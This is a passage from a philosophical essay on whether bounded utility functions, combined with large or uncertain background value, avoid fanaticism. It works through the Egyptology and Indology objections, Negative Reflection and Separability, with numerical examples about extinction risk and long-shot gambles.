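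Utility is more easily near-linear over small improvements to a future that will exist anyway, because the rest of that future acts as background. If the future is worth a, a 1 per cent improvement takes the total from b + a to b + 1.01a, and the hyperbolic agent counts the gain at no less than 99 per cent of its linear value even if the universe is otherwise empty. Forethought estimates that roughly 10^22 star systems are within our reach. If 10^52 lives were spread evenly over them, one system would hold 10^30, and her utility would depart from linear by only about one part in 10^22 in a decision about how to settle it. This background does not make the exponential agent's utility nearly linear, since 10^30 LE is still far more than her k.

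This local straightness helps the hyperbolic agent to rank improvements against each other, but not against survival. She values a certain improvement of 1 per cent as much as a reduction in the risk of catastrophe of about

0.01 × H/(H + a)

A risk-neutral agent would put the figure at 0.01. The bounded agent would put it at 0.0099 if H is 99 times a, but at 10^-42 if H is only 10^12 LE and a is 10^52 LE. In the second case, she would give up the improvement for almost any reduction in risk.

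Whether survival is better than extinction also depends on how bad the future might be. Forethought finds a lower limit on value very implausible, because a hell ten times the size seems about ten times as bad. Suppose value has no lower limit, and a happy society confined to the solar system is already close to the upper limit. A future that devoted 10^22 star systems to suffering would then be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. If the probability of such a future were above about 1 in 10^22, survival would have negative expected value, and an agent might do best to promote extinction.

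A large positive background removes much of this asymmetry. Suppose that survival leads either to a good future worth a or, with probability r, to a bad one worth −a. The hyperbolic agent wants humanity to survive if

r < (H − a) / 2H

For survival to be worth having, r must be below 0.25 when H is twice a, below 0.45 when H is ten times a, and below 0.495 when H is 100 times a, compared with 0.5 for a risk-neutral agent. If H is close to a, even a small chance of the bad future makes survival not worth having. When the background is much smaller than the future, a bounded agent may therefore rank AI risk reduction differently from a risk-neutral agent because she thinks it does harm, and not only because she thinks its probability is too low.

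### Gambling a good future on a larger one

People often adopt a bound because of a different kind of choice. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "Common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, without war or needless suffering. According to the essay, no future seems good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. A decision about whether to build a powerful but poorly understood AI system could take this form.

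Let C be the value of the utopia. The hyperbolic agent turns down the gamble, however good the larger future, only if H is below 999C. MacAskill finds even a milder gamble problematic, with a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a utopia 20 times as large. The agent turns that gamble down only if H is below 18C.

MacAskill nevertheless thinks that diminishing value only slightly weakens the case for longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most, and comes nowhere near defeating it. The thresholds support his claim over a wide range. If the utopia lasts a million years and people live for a hundred, it contains about 10^15 lives. An agent whose headroom is also 10^15 LE refuses both gambles and discounts the 10^52 future lives by a factor of 10^37. Yet she values the running long shot 10,000 times as much as saving 100 people, even on the simple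 model that ignores the chance of surviving anyway. His claim fails for agents with a much smaller headroom, such as an exponential agent with k at 10^10, and for projects whose chance of success is tiny compared with the good their resources could do now.

However, if the background is as large as the appeal to alien civilisations requires, she loses the caution that made the bound attractive. With a background of 10^54 LE, she accepts both gambles she refused, at least if the larger future in the 0.1 per cent gamble is much more than 1,000 times as valuable as the utopia.

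*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) proves that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unwelcome features. On reckless theories, a gamble with almost no chance of success is worth taking, however much it puts at stake, if the prize is big enough. On timid theories, avoiding a slight extra risk can be better than an improvement of any size. On non-transitive theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A bounded function of total value gives a timid theory, and a finite background changes only the scale at which the timidity appears.

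Suppose that a future of 10^52 lives is secure, and that a new AI system could make it larger at some risk of extinction. If the background is 10^12 LE, the hyperbolic agent refuses any added risk above about 10^-40, however much larger the future would become. If the background is 10^54 LE, she accepts a risk of up to 49.5 per cent to double the number of future lives, close to the 50 per cent that a risk-neutral agent would accept.

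## Whether distant, unaffected value should change what we ought to do

In every result so far, value that the agent cannot affect changes what she should choose. The hyperbolic agent with k at 10^10 LE saves 100 people for certain if there is no background, but takes the long shot if the background is 10^12 LE, even though she could save the same people in both cases. Some philosophers take this dependence as a reason to reject bounded utility.

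### Egypt and a known background

The complaint comes from population ethics, where Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised it against average utilitarianism in the 1980s. An average utilitarian who is deciding whether to have a child needs to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because a happy child raises the average only if other people's lives have been less happy on average. It seems absurd that the decision should depend on facts about ancient Egypt.

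Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, extends the objection to choices under risk. He assumes Background Independence, the principle that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when the same fixed amount of value is added to every outcome of both. If an agent's ranking violates this principle, the order of some pair of options depends on a fixed amount of value that events in ancient Egypt could have supplied.

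The hyperbolic agent violates it. In the running case, she switches from saving the 100 lives to taking the long shot when the background passes 9 × 10^10 LE. Suppose everything outside ancient Egypt adds up to 8.95 × 10^10 LE. She should then save the 100 people if the Egyptians' lives were worth 10^8 LE in total, but take the long shot if they were worth 10^9 LE.

In this example, she risks only a small mistake. At the lower total, the long shot is worth 99.6 per cent as much to her as the 100 lives. If she thinks the two figures for Egypt equally likely, she should give up no more than about a fifth of a life to find out which is right. But Wilkinson objects to her choice depending on the figure for Egypt, however little is at stake.

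His reason is that a hundredth apple may be worth less to someone than her first, but one more unit of moral value is, by definition, always an improvement of one unit. The agent can accept this and keep her bounded utility function, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave her attitude to risk open. The dispute is about whether that attitude may depend on how much value there already is.

Wilkinson denies that distant, unaffected value should change what we ought to do. In a forum discussion of his paper, where he posts as HaydenW, a commenter proposed using the arctangent of total welfare as a bounded utility function. Wilkinson agreed that this avoids fanaticism but makes choices depend on the background, and added, "So much the worse for that utility function". He thinks an agent comparing options should cancel out events that the choice doesn't affect. He finds bounded utility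 a little more plausible for choices that affect only the agent's own life.

### The Indus Valley and an uncertain background

The exponential agent rejects fanaticism but accepts Background Independence, because no known background changes her ranking. Wilkinson's Indology objection applies to agents like her. In the objection's example, all her uncertainty about the background concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and which archaeologists understand less well than ancient Egypt.

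If she rejects fanaticism, there is some probability so low that she doesn't prefer a long shot with that probability to some sure thing, however large the prize. By Background Independence, she still wouldn't prefer it whatever she learned about the Indus Valley. But if her uncertainty about the value there is wide enough and has heavy tails, the long shot stochastically dominates the sure thing, so she must prefer it now. According to Wilkinson, a Cauchy distribution has this effect if its scale is at least the value of the sure thing divided by the probability of the long shot, which is 10^11 LE in the running case. She therefore prefers the long shot even though she knows that enough excavation would end that preference, whatever the archaeologists found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

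The exponential agent with k at 10^10 LE is in this position. At every known background, she requires a probability above 10^-8, so she turns down a chance of 10^-9. But if her background follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10^12 LE, the long shot dominates. Her expected utilities are then all minus infinity, so her utility function can't rank the options and only dominance can.

An agent whose utility has both an upper and a lower limit never faces this problem. Her expected utility under uncertainty is the average of her expected utilities at each possible background. If the long shot has higher expected utility on average, it must also have higher expected utility at some of those backgrounds, so there is something she could learn that would support her choice. She therefore avoids the Indology objection, though the Egyptology objection still applies to her.

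Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, goes further and shows that the Indology objection can't support fanaticism at all, because it relies on Negative Reflection, a principle that fanatics themselves violate. According to this principle, if X would not be better than Y whatever the answer to some question, then X is not better than Y now.

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize, counted in lives, doubles with every toss. If value adds up without limit and an agent maximises its expectation, she ranks the game above any finite prize. Suppose she compares two independent games, the second of which gives one extra life whatever happens. The second game dominates, so it is better. But once she learns the second game's result, whatever it is, that game is worth only a finite number of lives, and the first game, still unplayed, is better.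 By Negative Reflection, the second game is not better than the first, which contradicts dominance. Russell shows that the same contradiction arises for every fanatical theory that respects dominance, though for some theories the prizes must grow faster.

Anyone who accepts the principle that we shouldn't hold preferences we know we would abandon has a reason to reject fanaticism. Every agent who maximises expected utility with a utility function bounded above and below satisfies this principle.

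Tarsney's proposal, on which an option is permissible unless another dominates it, also violates Negative Reflection. If the agent knows the background, she may choose either the 100 lives or the long shot, but if she is uncertain enough about it, she must choose the long shot. This is less troubling than the exponential agent's case, because nothing Tarsney's agent could learn would require her to change her mind.

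Russell also describes an everyday violation of Negative Reflection. Suppose that a wilderness hike and a stage show are so different that neither is better than the other, even if you add a free sticker to one of them. Option X gives you the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. Option Y gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails. X is better, because it has the same chances of the same experiences plus a chance of a sticker. But whichever way the coin lands, X isn't better than Y given that result. Anyone who thinks some goods are incomparable in this way must already give up Negative Reflection or stochastic dominance.

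### Why distant uncertainty might matter anyway

Tarsney argues that uncertainty about things an agent can't affect can determine what rationality requires of her, if she judges her options at least partly by the total value in the world. He admits that this seems implausible at first.

Background uncertainty means such an agent can no longer prefer the sure thing because it is safe. If the background is a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10^12 LE, saving 100 people guarantees nothing about the total, and the long shot gives her a better chance of reaching any given total. She could still prefer the sure thing if she cared only about the difference she makes, but she would then sometimes choose a dominated option.

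Some consequentialists add that remote trifles already matter on their view. A butterfly flapping its wings might eventually cause a storm, so a donor to a malaria charity would ideally take the butterfly into account. They ask why a butterfly outside our light cone, the region of space and time our actions can affect, shouldn't matter as well.

The comparison is weak. The donor has to consider the butterfly on Earth to predict the effects of her choice, because it might alter what her donation achieves. The distant butterfly can't alter those effects, and if it is also independent of them, it doesn't help her predict them. Anyone who lets it count has to care about the whole distribution of total value, not just the part she can change. That is a coherent position, but the relevance of the butterfly on Earth doesn't support it.

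### A chain of good trades

One argument for fanaticism, or recklessness, doesn't involve the background. Beckstead and Thomas use it to show that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. In Wilkinson's numerical version, we start with one life saved for certain and trade it for a 0.999999 chance of saving 10^10 lives. We then trade that for a 0.999999² chance of saving 10^(10^10) lives, and so on. Each trade gives up a millionth of the remaining probability for a vastly larger prize, so each looks like an improvement. After about 20.7 million trades, the probability is one in a billion. If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, this tiny chance is better than saving one life for certain, and further trades can make the chance as small as we like.

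To resist this conclusion, an agent must reject transitivity or refuse some trade no matter how large the new prize is. An agent with a bounded utility function eventually refuses. Suppose that each trade multiplies the prize by ten and again costs a millionth of the remaining probability. The hyperbolic agent accepts until her prize is about a million times her headroom, H (the background plus k). With no background, she makes 16 trades and stops at 10^16 lives. With a background of 10^54 LE, she makes 60 trades and stops at 10^60, still with a 99.99 per cent chance of winning.

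Once a timid agent stops taking further risks, no prize is large enough to make her continue. With no background value, she won't take an extra one-in-a-million risk to turn 10^16 lives into 10^52.

Wilkinson accepts that refusing one of these trades may seem a minor drawback, so he adds an argument from Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the payoffs of two options by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. The hyperbolic agent violates it. With no background, she prefers 100 lives for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^52, but if both payoffs are divided by 100, she prefers the gamble. Wilkinson objects that if a theory measures value on a scale with no natural unit or zero, as total utilitarianism does, it gives her no basis for treating the two cases differently.

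This objection is somewhat weaker when the background is large and grows along with the payoffs. With a background of 10^12 LE, the hyperbolic agent requires a probability of about 10^-10 to give up 100 lives for the long shot. If the payoffs and the background all grow tenfold, her threshold changes by about 1 per cent. Once the background is much larger than k, the size of k hardly matters, because she then judges the stakes in proportion to the whole world. But she still violates Scale Independence if only the payoffs grow.

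### Must the background cancel out?

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid agents let distant events influence them in bizarre ways. The next table adapts Russell's presentation of their argument to the hyperbolic agent, with k = 10^10 LE and no other background. N can be any number of lives.

| Lives | With probability 0.5 | With probability one in a million | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | N | 0 | 0 |
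| Option Y | 0 | 10^16 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 10^16 | 0 | 0 |
| X plus the galaxy | N + 10^16 | 0 | 0 |
| Y plus the galaxy | 10^16 | 10^16 | 0 |

Without the galaxy, X has about 500,000 times the expected utility of Y. With the galaxy, X has an expected utility of just under 0.5 and Y has about 0.5000005, so she chooses Y. She gives up an even chance of N lives, however large N is, for a one-in-a-million chance of 10^16. X pays off only when the galaxy is already flourishing, and in that case her utility is so close to its upper bound that N more lives add almost nothing.

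She violates Separability, the general principle that adding the same prospect elsewhere to two options never changes their ranking. Russell shows that if only the number of happy lives matters, nobody who respects stochastic dominance can accept this principle in full. His proof uses a St Petersburg game W, which creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The lottery X creates one life if an extra coin lands heads, and otherwise one fewer than twice as many lives as W. The lottery Y does the same with heads and tails reversed. X and Y each create 1, 3, 7 or more lives with the same probabilities, so W dominates both. By Separability, two copies of W must then be better than X and Y together. But however the coins land, X and Y together create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so they cannot be worse.

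A bounded agent can satisfy Separability by denying that only total value matters. In Russell's example, the agent's utility is the sum of one bounded function of nearby value and another of distant value. Distant events then never affect how she ranks options that only make a difference nearby. But she has to care where value is. Suppose both functions are hyperbolic with k = 10^10 LE, and there is no value nearby and 10^15 LE far away. Creating ten happy people nearby then matters as much to her as creating 100 billion far away.

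In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies to Russell with a weaker principle, Separability for Independent Options, which applies only when the added prospect is probabilistically independent of both options. The lotteries in Russell's proof depend on the same coins, so the principle doesn't apply to them and avoids his contradiction. It also doesn't cover the case in the table, where the galaxy flourishes exactly when X succeeds.

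The weaker principle still implies fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance. Pomatto and colleagues proved that if X has a higher expected value than Y, some independent background makes X stochastically dominate Y. X is therefore better with that background, and by the weaker principle it is also better without it. Wilkinson points out that this argument yields almost every verdict of expected value theory.

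If someone defending a bound agrees that independent distant events should make no difference, she has to rank options as a risk-neutral agent does, whatever the real background is like. She can keep the bound only by letting such events matter. This is the most serious consequence of the Egyptology objection for her position.

But it is unclear why we should accept the weaker principle once we have rejected the stronger one. Wilkinson considers deriving the weaker principle from a sure-thing principle, on which an option that is at least as good given every answer to a question is at least as good overall. But the two St Petersburg games show that a fanatic who respects dominance can't accept the sure-thing principle. He then considers a narrower version for cases where every answer leaves the agent with the same two options, each shifted by the same amount of value. This version avoids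 the contradiction, but it is close to the conclusion it is meant to support, and a defender of bounded utility has little reason to grant it.

### How much the background changes a nearly linear ranking

If a bounded utility function is nearly linear over the outcomes at stake, its ranking of options hardly depends on where on the curve the agent starts. Near-linearity should therefore weaken the Egyptology objection.

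For the hyperbolic agent, this relationship is exact. She counts a prize of a LE at a fraction w = H/(H + a) of its linear value, relative to a very small gain. If H grows by a small percentage, w grows by 1 − w times that percentage. A 1 per cent larger background therefore raises w by only about 0.01 per cent when w is 0.99, but by about 0.99 per cent when w is 0.01.

The background thus stops affecting her decisions only when the bound does too. With a background of 10^54 LE, she is nearly risk-neutral, and a billion LE more or less in ancient Egypt changes the probability she requires for the long shot by about one part in 10^47. With a background of 10^12 LE, she is still cautious about the size of the prize. A billion LE in Egypt then changes the probability she requires by about 0.1 per cent, while a background ten times larger makes it about ten times lower. In practice, cosmological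 estimates of the total background would matter more to her decision than facts about ancient Egypt.

Uncertainty protects her further against the details of history, even when the prize is far too large for near-linearity. Suppose that she learns that events in Egypt were worth Δ more than she assumed, and that the decay rate of her remaining uncertainty is ρ. The slope of her effective utility function then changes by a factor of at most e^(ρΔ) everywhere. The expected utility of each option's gain is made up of such slopes, so it changes by at most that factor too. The threshold is the ratio of two such gains, and so it changes by a factor of at most

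e^(2ρΔ)

The size of the prize doesn't appear in this formula. If the rest of the background has a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10^15 LE, a surprise of 10^9 LE changes her threshold by at most two parts in a million, for any increasing utility function. Under Tarsney's lower estimate of our uncertainty, an interquartile range of 10^9 LE, the same surprise could change it by a factor of up to 16.

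This also makes the Indology story less realistic. No amount of digging in the Indus Valley would remove most of an agent's uncertainty about the universe, so it would seldom undo the dominance that this uncertainty creates. Wilkinson can answer, correctly in the case of the exponential agent, that his objection concerns what the agent knows she would prefer if she learned everything, not what archaeologists could tell her.

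A large or very uncertain background mostly answers the Egyptology objection if the worry is that people would need to study remote history before they could act well. The objection remains as a matter of principle, because anyone who thinks that unaffected value must make no difference at all will reject the hyperbolic function even where the difference is one part in 10^47.

### How far the long odds return

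A large background brings back much of the fanaticism that the bound was supposed to prevent. The next table shows the maximum number of lives the hyperbolic agent would give up for a small chance of an unlimited prize. This maximum is approximately the probability of the prize multiplied by H, whereas a fanatic has no maximum.

| Known background (LE) | Most lives given up for a chance of 10^-9 | Most lives given up for a chance of 10^-20 |
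|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10^-10 |
| 10^12 | 1,000 | 10^-8 |
| 10^20 | 10^11 | 1 |
| 10^54 | 10^45 | 10^34 |

With a background of 10^20 LE, she would give up as many lives as there have ever been for a one-in-a-billion chance of a vast enough gain. With a background of 10^54 LE, she would give up 10^34 lives for a chance of one in 10^20, which is as extreme as many of the choices people cite against fanaticism. She is also vulnerable again to a version of Pascal's mugging. If the mugger demands money that would save one life and promises a vast enough gain, she will pay whenever her credence that he will deliver is above about 10^-54.

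She still isn't a fanatic in the strict sense, because at any finite background there is a probability below which no prize is enough. This remains true under uncertainty, since her effective utility function is an average of bounded functions and so is also bounded. But that probability depends on how large or uncertain the universe is, not on what seems reasonable to her.

Wilkinson uses this to argue that rejecting fanaticism is not worth the trouble. He cites Tarsney's estimate that, in cases like the running example, our actual uncertainty makes long shots dominant at probabilities of one in a billion, and probably lower. Someone who rejects fanaticism would then still have to accept many choices that seem fanatical. This is persuasive if she wanted to avoid all long shots at astronomical value. It is less persuasive if she wanted to avoid having to accept any offer that names a large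 enough number, because given the real background she may still be free to refuse a chance of 10^-30.

Wilkinson also doubts the intuitions that make these choices look unacceptable. He cites a study in which mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a chance of 1 in a million. In another study, many people judged an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. If people treat 1 per cent as zero, their reactions to one in a billion are weak evidence of how we should choose. But these findings are a reason for less confidence on both sides. Evidence that people handle small probabilities badly is no evidence that we should multiply those probabilities by enormous values.

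An exponential utility function would keep her cautious at every background, but only by giving extreme weight to tiny chances of enormous losses, as described earlier. Any other function that is bounded above and always favours 100 lives over a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize has the same drawback. Saving 100 people must then always close at least a billionth of the gap between her utility and its upper limit. Each loss of 100 must therefore widen the gap by at least a billionth, so her utility has no lower bound. This makes her fanatical about losses, because even a tiny chance of a large enough loss would outweigh any sure gain.

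Russell proves a more general version of this result. Instead of assuming a utility function, he assumes Background Independence, stochastic dominance, a weak sure-thing principle, and some conditions on which outcomes are possible and comparable. Together these imply fanaticism about gains, losses, or both.

An agent with limits on both sides must therefore refuse the long shot at some backgrounds and accept it at others. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) argues more broadly that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable, because no one can satisfy them in full generality without giving up other plausible principles. He leaves room for preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical, and doesn't conclude that we should all be fanatics.
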